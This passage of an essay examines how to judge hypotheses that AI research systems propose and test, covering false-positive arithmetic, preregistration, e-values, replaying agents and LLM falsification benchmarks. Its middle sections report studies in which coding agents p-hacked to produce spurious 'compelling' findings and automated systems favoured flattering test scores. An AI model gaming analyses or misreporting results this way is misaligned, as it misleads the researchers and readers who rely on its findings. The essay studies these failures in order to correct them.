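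probability that a significant finding is true = (power × prior) / (power × prior + 0.05 × (1 − prior))

The first term counts true hypotheses that pass the test, and the second counts false ones that pass by chance. If half of the hypotheses are true and the power is 80 percent, the share of passing hypotheses that are true is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.025), or 94 percent. If only one in 20 is true, the share is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0475), or 46 percent. The underpowered study above would give a lower share in both cases.

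| Share of hypotheses that are true | With 80% power | With 29% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 85% |
| 1 in 20 | 46% | 23% |

John Ioannidis used a version of this formula in 2005 to argue that most published research findings are false. His conclusion depends on the assumed prior, and nobody knows the prior for hypotheses from an LLM. It is probably lower for a system that proposes hundreds of ideas than for a researcher who tests one well-supported theory. If one successful study raised the probability that a hypothesis is true from 5 to 46 percent, a second successful study with 80 percent power would raise it to 93 percent.

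### What new participants repair

When researchers test a false hypothesis on new participants and fix the analysis beforehand, p falls below 0.05 in 5 percent of studies, whether the hypothesis came from an established theory or from a search through a million patterns. For example, Sengupta and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis behind EXPERIGEN's sign-up form before the company tried the form on new visitors. The number of ideas the system had gone through earlier is therefore no reason to doubt that the new design worked.

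But the guarantee applies to a single study of a false hypothesis and doesn't limit how many false hypotheses reach that stage. If one in 20 of the tested hypotheses is true, more than half of those with significant follow-ups in the example above are still false, even though every follow-up used new participants.

Selective reporting can also bring back the selection effect. A laboratory that runs 100 follow-ups on false hypotheses can expect about five successes. If it publishes only those five, each will look like a clean confirmation. If researchers see the results before choosing among five defensible ways to exclude participants or measure the outcome, the false positive rate can rise from 5 percent to as much as 23 percent. The false positive rate also doesn't show whether the test was demanding, which is a separate problem when the system that proposed the hypothesis chooses the test.

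### Prediction against accommodation

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it should matter if the hypothesis or the data came first. A hypothesis predicts data if it implied them before anyone had them, and accommodates data if someone built or chose it to fit them. William Whewell held that a theory gains more support from successful predictions than from facts it accommodates, but John Stuart Mill thought such predictions impress mainly the uninformed.

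A logical argument supports Mill's view. Suppose one economist predicts that people will give more after a leader's large gift because they expect others to follow, and another thinks of the same explanation after reading the results. Both now have the same hypothesis and the same data. Bayes's rule uses the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and that probability does not depend on who thought of the hypothesis or when.

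An example from Patrick Maher in 1988 supports the opposite conclusion. One person watches 99 coin flips and then writes down a hypothesis that fits them all. Another correctly predicts all 99 flips beforehand. If both say that the next flip will be heads, nearly everyone would trust the second person more. Predicting 99 flips correctly is strong evidence of a reliable method, whereas anyone can describe flips that have already happened.

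John Worrall argued that how well data support a hypothesis depends on whether somebody used them to construct it, not on when they became known. On this view, the long-known drift in Mercury's orbit supports general relativity because Einstein did not adjust the theory to fit it. Peter Lipton pointed out that people who already know the data have a motive to fudge a hypothesis until it fits. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that fitting a hypothesis to known data risks overfitting, in which the hypothesis follows the noise in the data as well as the pattern. They concluded that prediction loses its advantage over this kind of fitting when we know that the scientist guarded against overfitting.

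These answers suggest that a prediction is valuable mainly because it rules out a hidden search. Someone who knew exactly how a researcher had searched could discount the old data by the right amount instead of discarding them. This is hardly possible with people, because nobody can wipe a scientist's memory and see what hypothesis she would have formed from slightly different data. But a computer program can be rerun from scratch on altered data, and one of the remedies below depends on this.

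### Whether AI systems pick the flattering result

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this on two systems that automate machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Machine-learning researchers divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between models, and a test set that should play no part in any choice. Both systems make several attempts at a project and use an LLM to pick the best.

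The researchers selected five attempts from each of 20 projects. In each group of five, one attempt had the best training, validation and test scores. The researchers then made a second version in which they reversed only the order of the test scores, so that this attempt had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test set would choose the same attempts in both versions. Each system made 200 choices per version.

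| Attempt chosen | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 0% | 49% | 1% | 10% |

Both systems favoured attempts that did well on the test set, though The AI Scientist v2 did so much more strongly. This inflates the reported test score for the same reason that the best of 20 false hypotheses looks good. The experiment covers only two systems from 2025 and a machine-learning task, so its percentages do not apply to social science. But a system that chooses between analyses of an experiment after seeing their p-values has much the same problem.

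The economists Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested this more directly in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress. The trial had 2,000 participants, and each outcome was measured after 6 and 12 months. They asked coding agents like Claude Code for one "compelling, defensible finding", and repeated this on about 100 simulated data sets. An honest single test would reach p ≤ 0.05 about 5 percent of the time. GPT-6-Luna reported such a result 98 percent of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 54 percent.

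By the formula for false hypotheses, reporting the best of about 76 independent tests would give 98 percent, and reporting the best of about 15 would give 54 percent. There were only 18 outcomes, so GPT-6-Luna was probably also choosing among subgroups and control variables. When the researchers ran its chosen analyses on new simulated data sets, only 4.1 to 5.9 percent of the results were significant, which suggests that the analyses themselves were sound and that the false findings came from choosing them after seeing the data.

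The agents did almost the same with real data. The team shuffled the treatment labels in data from three published experiments or added an imaginary treatment, so that no effect could exist. GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant effect in 97 percent of 102 data sets.

These figures describe agents whose users wanted a finding, and the prompt's wording encouraged a search, though it also asked the agents to discuss how exploratory the finding was. Behaviour varied with the task. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave agents data from a classic study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not, and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6-Luna was at least twice as likely to choose a given measure of employment when that measure produced the lowest p-value. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had reported a false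 finding in 74 percent of the simulated trials, declined to lead with the smallest of about 30 p-values and kept to the same analysis whether or not it looked favourable.

Readers would have trouble noticing any of this. Two other LLMs reviewed GPT-6-Luna's minimum-wage analyses and judged up to 99.5 percent of them methodologically sound. Luo and colleagues had an LLM judge whether papers written by automated systems contained selective reporting. Half of the papers did. The LLM was right 53.5 percent of the time when it saw only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 70 percent of the time when it also saw the system's logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code.

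### What EXPERIGEN corrects for

EXPERIGEN refines each starting idea through a chain of tests, and the longer the chain, the stricter its significance threshold. If a chain has T steps, Sengupta and colleagues accept a hypothesis only when its p-value is below 0.05 / T. This is the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false positive among T tests at or below 5 percent. Their comparisons of different versions used four steps, so the threshold was 0.0125.

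The correction covers only one chain, but a search consists of many. If 30 chains all start from false ideas and each has a 5 percent risk of a false acceptance, the search will produce 1.5 false acceptances on average. If the chains are also independent, the chance of at least one is 79 percent. Dividing 0.05 by all 120 tests instead would lower the threshold to about 0.0004. Many of the system's findings would easily pass this threshold, such as the advantage of early replies on Change My View (p < 10⁻¹⁶), but hypotheses that only just passed the original one are more doubtful.

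The Bonferroni correction assumes a list of tests fixed in advance, but within each chain EXPERIGEN writes each new version of a hypothesis after seeing how the last one did on the same data. The correction would also have to include the tests EXPERIGEN might have run if the early results had been different, and nobody can count them.

However, when the team compared EXPERIGEN with other systems, it counted a hypothesis as valid only if its features also had significant predictive power in held-out data, again with a Bonferroni correction, rather than relying on these thresholds. The 157 significant hypotheses in that comparison had therefore passed a test on data that the search had not used. Data scientists also reviewed accepted hypotheses, which is useful but does not test them again, and rejected fewer than 5 percent of EXPERIGEN's, compared with 20 to 25 percent for the earlier systems.

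Neither kind of correction helps when an association is real but its explanation is wrong. For example, "I ask unanimous consent" was more common among Republicans in the speeches that EXPERIGEN searched, and it would also have been more common among them in held-out speeches from the same sessions.

### Held-out data and preregistration

The simplest remedy is to set data aside before the search, but this reduces statistical power. An experiment with 98 people per group has 80 percent power to detect a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Holding out half of the participants leaves 49 per group for the final test, which lowers its power to about 50 percent. The search also has less data. These losses matter little for a website with millions of visitors but are serious for a public goods game with a few dozen groups.

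Held-out data also provide an independent test only once. A team that tests a hypothesis on them, revises it and tests it again on the same data has started a new search. The systems that Luo and colleagues studied came to favour high test scores in this way. Ludwig and Mullainathan avoided the problem by leaving their last court records unopened until a journal had accepted their article.

Preregistration stops a researcher from changing the hypothesis or the analysis to suit the results. It costs little money but reduces flexibility, because a better analysis that the researcher thinks of halfway through counts only as exploratory. It works best when the data do not exist yet, since it is hard to prove that neither the researcher nor an AI agent has already looked at an old data set. Researchers can also file many plans and mention only the one that succeeded. According to Thomas and colleagues,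 registries try to prevent this by blocking near-duplicates or by making every plan public after a set time.

### Testing in stages with e-values

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the researcher decided in advance when to stop collecting data. If a researcher checks the result after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, the false positive rate rises to about 14 percent. An automated system that plans each experiment after seeing the last one needs a measure of evidence that remains valid under repeated checking.

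An e-value is a number that cannot be negative and that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. It is like the payout from a one-dollar fair bet against "no effect". Someone who starts with one dollar and keeps reinvesting the winnings in fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. So a researcher can keep the false positive rate to at most 5 percent by multiplying the e-values from successive experiments, stopping at any time, and rejecting "no effect" only if the product has reached 20.

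One standard way to turn a p-value into an e-value is:

e = 1 / (2 × √p)

Three experiments with p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02 give e-values of 5, 2.5 and 3.5. Their product is about 44, which passes the threshold. Another experiment with p = 0.5 would multiply this product by 0.7 and so count against the hypothesis.

POPPER, a system that Kexin Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses LLM-based agents to derive measurable consequences from a hypothesis and test them one after another. It combines the results as e-values and continues until it has enough evidence or stops without it.

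The drawback is that each experiment must meet a higher standard. With the conversion above, a single study needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20 on its own. Each e-value must also be valid given everything the system has already seen, which in practice requires new data or existing data the system has not used. The threshold of 20 applies to one hypothesis, so a team with 20 hypotheses would need an e-value of 400 for each to keep the overall risk at 5 percent. The e-values measure evidence for a hypothesis's predicted consequences, and a rival hypothesis may predict the same ones.

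### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues take advantage of the fact that one can reset an AI agent and run it again. Their method estimates how much more often the agent picks an analysis when that analysis looks good:

1. The agent studies the full data set, chooses an analysis and reports its p-value, p.
2. A program draws many random subsamples, in most of the tests a tenth the size of the full data set, and runs the chosen analysis on each. It sorts them into a favourable pile, where the p-value is no larger than p, and an unfavourable pile.
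3. Fresh copies of the agent, with the same instructions, each study one subsample and choose their own analysis. The researchers record the share that choose the original one, a₁ in the favourable pile and a₀ in the unfavourable one.
4. The corrected p-value is:

corrected p = (p × a₁) / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both piles, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value does not change. This gives a numerical answer to the old dispute about accommodation. Data the agent had already seen count in full if they did not influence its choice of analysis, and count less the more they influenced it.

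One example used survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. The instructions came from an imaginary pro-immigration think tank that wanted the most compelling finding for a policy briefing. GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six questions about welfare. It led with the result that people in countries with more immigrants are less inclined to hold the government responsible for the unemployed (p = 0.0123). In its log, it called the additional regressions a "breadth check". In the replays, it chose the same analysis 79 times out of 500 in the favourable pile and 32 times out of 500 in the unfavourable one. The formula raises the p-value to 0.030, so the evidence was weaker than it looked but still significant.

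In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction lowered GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98 to 5.1 percent, and with the three altered real experiments it lowered the rate from 97 to 5.9 percent. However, the corrected test has less power to detect a real effect than a test planned in advance. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the planned test detected the effect 79 percent of the time and the corrected test 49.5 percent. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99 and 88 percent.

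The method also needs many replays. The team used up to 640 for each simulated data set and 3,000 for the minimum-wage study. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials with no effect, no replay chose the original analysis, so there was nothing to estimate and the test treated the result as not significant. The method therefore suits a question with a limited range of sensible analyses better than a request to find something interesting.

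It also assumes that the agent selects in much the same way on small samples as on the full sample, and describes its analyses accurately enough for the replays to match them. The user must not rewrite the instructions after seeing results, because the user's decisions can't be replayed.

Asking the agent to correct its own p-value takes less computation but does not work. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted the 26 analyses it had run and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, it counted from 6 to 194 analyses. A valid list would also have to include analyses the agent would have reported on other data, and in at least a quarter of its replays it chose one that was not among the 26. The list was therefore too short for a valid correction, although correcting for it still removed the finding's statistical significance. The replay correction gave a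 p-value of 0.053. In the simulated trials, the agents often mentioned a correction in their reports but never returned the corrected p-value for the main finding.

### Preregistering for the next LLM

Preregistration offers little protection when an LLM produces the data, as in studies that simulate participants or use an LLM to label texts. The researcher can privately try hundreds of prompts and preregister the one that gives the desired answer. Thomas and colleagues propose that the researcher settle the prompts, settings and analysis on current LLMs, preregister them with rules about which future LLMs qualify, and run the study on the first qualifying LLM released afterwards. The researcher cannot tune the prompts to that LLM because it does not exist yet when they are preregistered.

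They tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, LLMs judged whether AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020. None should have been AI-written. In the other, LLMs compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. It should be the second day about half the time. The team ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 LLMs and called a combination a successful hack if it moved the result at least three percentage points in the desired direction.

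When a hack worked on one LLM, it usually failed on the next, in 17 of 23 cases with the reviews and 32 of 44 with the diaries. The team then preregistered its own experiment in March 2026 and waited for the next LLM to be released. Six of seven hacks that had worked on the previous LLM failed on the new one.

Some of these hacks probably worked by luck, since a shift of three points among 100 diaries is well within chance. In the diary task, 24 percent of all usable combinations crossed the threshold, and 27 percent of the successful hacks crossed it again on the next LLM, so having worked before was hardly an advantage. That is what one would hope for from a fresh test, but it also means that the experiment provides little evidence about prompts that shift answers strongly and reliably. Such a bias might well carry over to another LLM, especially one from the same company.

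The main drawback is the wait for the next eligible LLM, which would have been a median of about 10 days for someone who preregistered on a random day of the study period. In the diary task, when the researchers built in a real difference between the days, the next LLM detected it about as often as a second run of the same LLM.

Researchers such as Wang and colleagues could apply this protocol to simulated followers by fixing the prompts and the game before the next LLM comes out. This would make it harder to adjust the simulation until the followers behaved as the hypothesis predicts. But the next LLM may repeat its predecessor's errors about how people behave, and only a study with human participants can reveal them.

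## When the system that proposed a hypothesis also designs its test

Recruiting new participants and fixing the analysis in advance keep a chance pattern in old data from being mistaken for evidence, but they do not ensure that the test is demanding. That depends on the choice of situations, wording, measures and standard of success. In S-Researcher and AUTO-PSYCH, the system that proposed the hypothesis makes many of these choices.

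### Four ways to make a test easy

Suppose a system has proposed that leaders raise giving by changing what followers expect of one another, and now designs an experiment to test this.

The system might compare a leader who gives 2 tokens with one who gives 16, and predict larger gifts after 16. Reciprocity predicts the same. If the result has a probability of 0.95 under either explanation, observing it doesn't change their relative odds, however many people take part. People also choose tests that favour their own hypotheses. In the comments on a blog post by Jessica Hullman, *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), a reader recalls an old dispute over whether Nash equilibrium, a standard solution concept in game theory, predicts how people play. Believers and sceptics each ran experiments with the type of game that supported their view.

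The system's operationalization of its hypothesis can also produce the predicted result by itself. For example, the system might ask followers to write down what they expect the others to give just before they decide on their own gift. Someone who has just written "15" may feel awkward about giving 3. Expectations and gifts would then be correlated even if expectations don't normally influence what followers give.

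A criterion can be too lenient even when the researchers preregister it. Suppose the system counts its hypothesis as supported if expectations and gifts have any significant positive correlation. With 800 followers, a correlation of 0.1 would usually pass, although it accounts for only 1 percent of the variation in gifts. A stricter criterion might require the leader effect to shrink by at least half when the experimenters fix followers' expectations.

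Finally, the judge may share the proposer's assumptions. Suppose 100 followers each explain their gifts in one sentence, and the LLM that proposed the hypothesis sorts the answers. Of these, 25 clearly mention what the follower expected of others, 25 clearly mention repaying the leader, and 50 are ambiguous, such as "I didn't want to let the group down". If the LLM reads every ambiguous answer as a statement about expectations, it will count 75 answers for its own hypothesis and 25 for repayment.

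### The 2-4-6 task

Psychologists have studied the first of these faults, the choice of convenient cases, since Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

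The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Six students announced it correctly on their first try, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one announced nothing. The most common mistake was "numbers that increase by two". A student with that idea would try 8, 10, 12, learn that it fitted the rule, and grow more confident. This is a positive test, in which the hypothesis predicts that the effect will occur. No positive test could have exposed the mistake, because numbers that increase by two are always in increasing order. The student needed a negative test, a case that should not fit if the hypothesis is right, such as 2, 4, 7.

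For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that contradicted the student's stated reasons by the number that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 among the six students who were right the first time and 0.24 among those who were wrong. The six also tried more sets before announcing a rule, 8 on average compared with fewer than 4 for the others. Three students who were told their rule was wrong then announced the same rule in different words.

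### The same puzzle for LLMs

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the puzzle for LLMs. Each game starts from three numbers that fit four different rules, any of which may be the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 rounds, the LLM states its current guess, proposes three numbers and learns whether the numbers fit the hidden rule, but not whether its guess is correct. The test set had 80 games.

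To measure bias, the researchers had another LLM translate each guess into a short program, which checked whether the next three numbers fitted the guess. They then calculated Wason's ratio over all the games, counting tests up to the first correct guess:

I:C = number of incompatible tests / number of compatible tests

They tested eight LLMs, running three of them both with and without written reasoning before each answer, which gave eleven cases. The ratio was below 1 in all eleven (0.14 to 0.72), so every LLM mostly proposed numbers that fitted its own guess. LLMs with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

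The team then tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the LLM to pick a feature of the last example and test numbers with the opposite feature. "Dual-Goal" replaces "fits" and "does not fit" with two invented categories, DAX and MED, and asks for the rule behind each. According to the paper's summary, such prompts raised rule discovery from 42 to 56 percent on average, but those figures cover only the six cases in which the LLM reasoned first. In the other five, Think-in-Opposites raised average success from about 19 to 25 percent and Dual-Goal lowered it to 13, so the average for the two prompts together was still about 19 percent. Across all eleven cases, the prompts raised average success from about 32 to 39 percent.

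Less biased testing probably explains only part of the improvement. Think-in-Opposites also lengthened the reasoning of four of the five models for which the paper gives lengths, and longer reasoning may help by itself. When the researchers switched reasoning on in the three models that allow both modes, all three found more rules even though their tests became more one-sided. One model's success rate rose from 23 to 34 percent while its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19.

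The criterion of success was also generous, because a game counted as solved if any of the 45 guesses was right. An LLM could guess the rule once, drop it and still succeed, although a scientist who did that would not have discovered anything.

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained some of the models on answers produced under the opposites prompt, so that they would not need the prompt. What they learned carried over to a different game, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine, though the prompt still worked better there.

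### When a positive test is the right one

Wason designed his puzzle so that positive tests would fail to expose a wrong guess. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that whether positive tests fail depends on how the guess relates to the correct rule. In the table, the guess is always "increasing by 2" and the correct rule varies. "Yes" and "no" are the experimenter's answers.

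| Correct rule | The guess is | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Too narrow | None | 2, 4, 7 (yes) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 (no) | None |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1, 3, 5 (no) | 4, 6, 2 (yes) |
| Decreasing | Entirely wrong | 6, 8, 10 (no) | 9, 5, 1 (yes) |
| Increasing by 2 | Correct | None | None |

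The starting example 2, 4, 6 already rules out "decreasing", but a scientist with a bad hypothesis and no such example could be in that position.

A tester does not know which row applies, but can still estimate which kind of test is more likely to expose an error. Suppose the guess and the correct rule each cover a share p of all cases. If the guess wrongly includes a share x of all cases, it must also wrongly leave out a share x, because the two are the same size. So:

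chance that a positive test refutes the guess = x / p

chance that a negative test refutes it = x / (1 − p)

About one in six random sets of three numbers is in increasing order. At that rate, a positive test is five times as likely as a negative one to refute a wrong guess that covers as many sets as the rule does. Wason's students went wrong because their guesses were much narrower than the rule. Klayman and Ha conclude that positive testing is often sensible for uncommon events. On Change My View, for instance, most replies fail to change the poster's mind. A researcher with a hypothesis about which replies succeed will find errors faster by checking the replies it predicts will succeed than by searching the rest for unexpected successes.

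They distinguish testing a hypothesis where it predicts "no" (a negative test) from testing it where it is most likely to be wrong, and only the second is always good advice. Tests of a mechanism often need both. For example, Jack and Recalde's evidence against signalling came from a negative test. They looked at informed residents, whom the leader's gift should hardly have influenced if it worked as a signal.

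### Games in which only a negative test can help

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, point out that Jhaveri and colleagues did not track whether each guess was too narrow, too broad or something else. Their own benchmark tracks this, and it uses categories of things instead of numbers. The LLM sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and must find the hidden category, which here is "animals". The items all come from a narrower category, vertebrates, so the natural first guess is too narrow. If the LLM guesses "vertebrates" and tests a dog, a trout and a robin, they will all fit. To discover that its guess is too narrow, it has to test an animal that is not a vertebrate, such as a beetle.

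Twelve LLMs each played 100 games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the category in 75 percent of its games, and only 27 percent of its tests were positive. Among the models that answer without reasoning at length first, 66 to 82 percent of tests were positive, and the best of them found the category in 41 percent of games. Across all twelve models, those with a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.78). Reasoning models generally found the category more often, but two small ones, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, did worse than every non-reasoning model.

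An LLM labelled how each guess related to the answer. For nearly all the players, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns, which is the one situation where only a negative test can refute it. The correlation therefore holds for games where guesses are mostly too narrow, and does not show that negative tests are better in general.

Considering the wrong kind of rule also caused failures, and better testing would not fix that. In 92 percent of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point guessed a rule about spelling, such as that all the words begin with the same letter. A player in this position needs a new idea, because refuting one spelling rule may only lead it to another.

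The benchmark also provides some evidence about a shared judge, because in every game the same LLM both played and, in separate calls, gave the answers. When a person checked a sample, most of the LLMs agreed with the human labels 85 to 95 percent of the time. After accounting for test choice, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that errors by the answering LLM made no clear difference to success. But it is easy to look up whether a beetle is an animal, while no reference work settles whether "I didn't want to let the group down" expresses an expectation or a sense of obligation.

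### From puzzles to research agents

It is less certain whether agents behave the same way in real research as they do in these games. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that LLM-based agents often ignored contradictory evidence and left hypotheses untested. This persisted across scaffolds, the software that gives an LLM prompts and tools and organises its work. This is less hopeful than the gains from the opposites prompt, though an agent has far fewer ways to avoid a test in a game with one hidden rule.

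*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that makes an agent record how probable it considers each hypothesis before and after testing. The evidence did not overturn the hypotheses the agent had rated highly at the start. According to the paper, either those ratings were justified or the agent did not test those hypotheses severely enough. The record makes this problem visible, but finding out which explanation is correct would take harder tests, preferably from a designer with no stake in the answer.

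### Whether the most informative experiment is enough

AUTO-PSYCH chooses its questions by expected information gain, so it avoids tests for which all the listed theories predict the same result. This rules out one kind of easy test, but the questions it chooses may still fail to distinguish a listed theory from rivals that are not on the list.

Suppose the list contains two theories of how followers respond to a leader who can give up to 10 tokens. In one, followers match the leader's gift in full, and in the other they give half as much. The theories differ most when the leader gives 10, where they predict gifts of 10 and 5, so the system tests that case. If followers actually match the leader up to 5 tokens and never give more, they will give 5, as the half-matching theory predicts, and repeating the experiment will confirm that theory every time. If the leader gave 4, followers would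 give 4 instead of the predicted 2, but the system has no reason to try this once the full-matching theory is ruled out. If the leader's gifts were drawn at random from 1 to 10, every value except 10 would contradict the half-matching theory.

AUTO-PSYCH has some protection because its experiments use many different questions. Of the 288 pairs of coin sequences in its nine human experiments, 262 were unique, which gave its critic component more chances to detect a failure.

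### Theory-driven experiments against random ones

Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated this problem on a larger scale in a study first released in 2022 and published in *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026. Their simulated scientists try to learn about an artificial world made of overlapping clusters of points in many dimensions. Each scientist's theory is an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses observations into a few numbers and reconstructs them. The scientists may choose their next observation to confirm their theory, to refute it, to explore where theories disagree, to find something unlike anything they have seen, or at random.

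The researchers scored each theory on the data its scientist had collected and on a representative sample of the whole world. Scientists who chose experiments at random ended up with better theories of the world than those who tried to confirm, refute or compare theories. The latter scientists seemed to be succeeding because their theories fitted the narrower data they had gathered. In a reply under Jessica Hullman's post, Dubova says that she and her colleagues had expected refutation and comparison to work best, but could not find any setting in which they did.

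The result depends on the simulated world and on what counts as a good theory. The score rewards accuracy equally everywhere, but another commenter argues that scientists may reasonably prefer one strong, simple pattern to a slightly better account of everything. Hullman objects that drawing experiments at random requires describing the space to draw from, and that somebody's theory of what matters will shape that description. Alsobay and colleagues faced this problem when they varied 14 settings of the public goods game, because people had to choose the 14. Hullman also doubts that researchers can pick "at random" without following a hunch. Dubova herself, quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*, considers it too early to give up carefully designed experiments.

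Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, tried a more realistic version in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023). The data came from four established models of human thinking, including one of how people choose between gambles. The simulated scientist fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model of choices, and added ten experimental conditions in each of 50 rounds. On each of the four models, the team compared four strategies for picking conditions with picking them at random. In these 16 comparisons, random picking did reliably better eight times, reliably worse once, and about equally well seven times.

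Choosing the conditions on which two theories disagreed most did worse than random choice for all four models, with errors 1 to 39 percent larger. The only strategy that beat random choice, for the gambles, was looking for conditions where the current theory should fail worst, and its advantage was about 2 percent.

Musslick and colleagues blame narrow sampling, and the strategies that relied on a theory did collect less varied data throughout. But the correlation they cite in support, 0.51 between the variety of the data and the final error, links more variety to more error, the opposite of what their explanation implies. This is probably because they pooled four tasks that differ greatly in both quantities.

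These results seem to conflict with those from ATLAS, which needed far fewer experiments than random choice. The most likely reason is that ATLAS's candidate theories could represent the rules it was looking for, while a logistic regression could only approximate the four models of thinking. Éltető and colleagues had warned of this risk when every candidate is badly wrong.

### Dividing the roles

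The obvious remedy is to have someone else design the test. A designer who did not propose the hypothesis has less reason to choose cases or wording that favor it. AUTO-PSYCH partly does this by using separate components for theories, experiments and criticism. However, all the components run on the same LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so if one misses a rival explanation, the others may miss it too. A different LLM may also miss many of the same explanations, given how similar the hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' study were.

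A human team brings different knowledge to the design of a test, but it can also choose weak rival theories for comparison, as when AutoCog's researchers left the threshold theory out of their follow-up study.

An advocate of a rival explanation would be less likely to allow that. Before anyone collects data, the two sides can agree on the experiment and which results would count against each of them. A defender of reciprocity would object to a comparison between a gift of 2 tokens and one of 16, and might ask for a condition in which a computer draws the leader's gift. Such an agreement guards against uninformative cases and lenient criteria. It does not protect against an explanation that neither side has thought of, or a measure that both wrongly trust. AutoCog has automated part of the idea with its paired experiments, one in favour of each theory. But one system represents both sides,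 and both experiments are limited to a single type of task.

Neither arrangement shows whether a result depends on how the concept was turned into a study. Several teams can test this by operationalizing the hypothesis separately, as in the project by Landy and colleagues, where different versions of a study often gave opposite results. If expectations explain the leader effect, the effect should weaken whether experimenters fix followers' expectations by using computer players, giving a truthful report about earlier groups, or letting the group talk first. Separate teams can still share a mistaken assumption, especially if each "team" is the same LLM with a new prompt. AUTO-PSYCH's three replicates all used the same web page template, so they did not vary the operationalization.

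Drawing some of the cases at random is the cheapest change. Systems have mostly used random designs as a comparison in simulations, as ATLAS and AutoCog did, but a system could also reserve part of each human experiment for them. Suppose AUTO-PSYCH drew 8 of its 32 pairs at random from all the possible ones, and its leading theory was badly wrong about a tenth of these. The chance that at least one such pair would appear is:

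1 − 0.9^8 = 57 percent in one round

1 − 0.9^24 = 92 percent in three rounds

Each pair gets 40 answers, so the theory's prediction for a single pair would have to be off by about 16 percentage points before the error could be distinguished from chance. Random pairs take up a quarter of the questions that would otherwise separate the listed theories. They would reveal a favourable selection of sequences, but not a problem with the type of trial.
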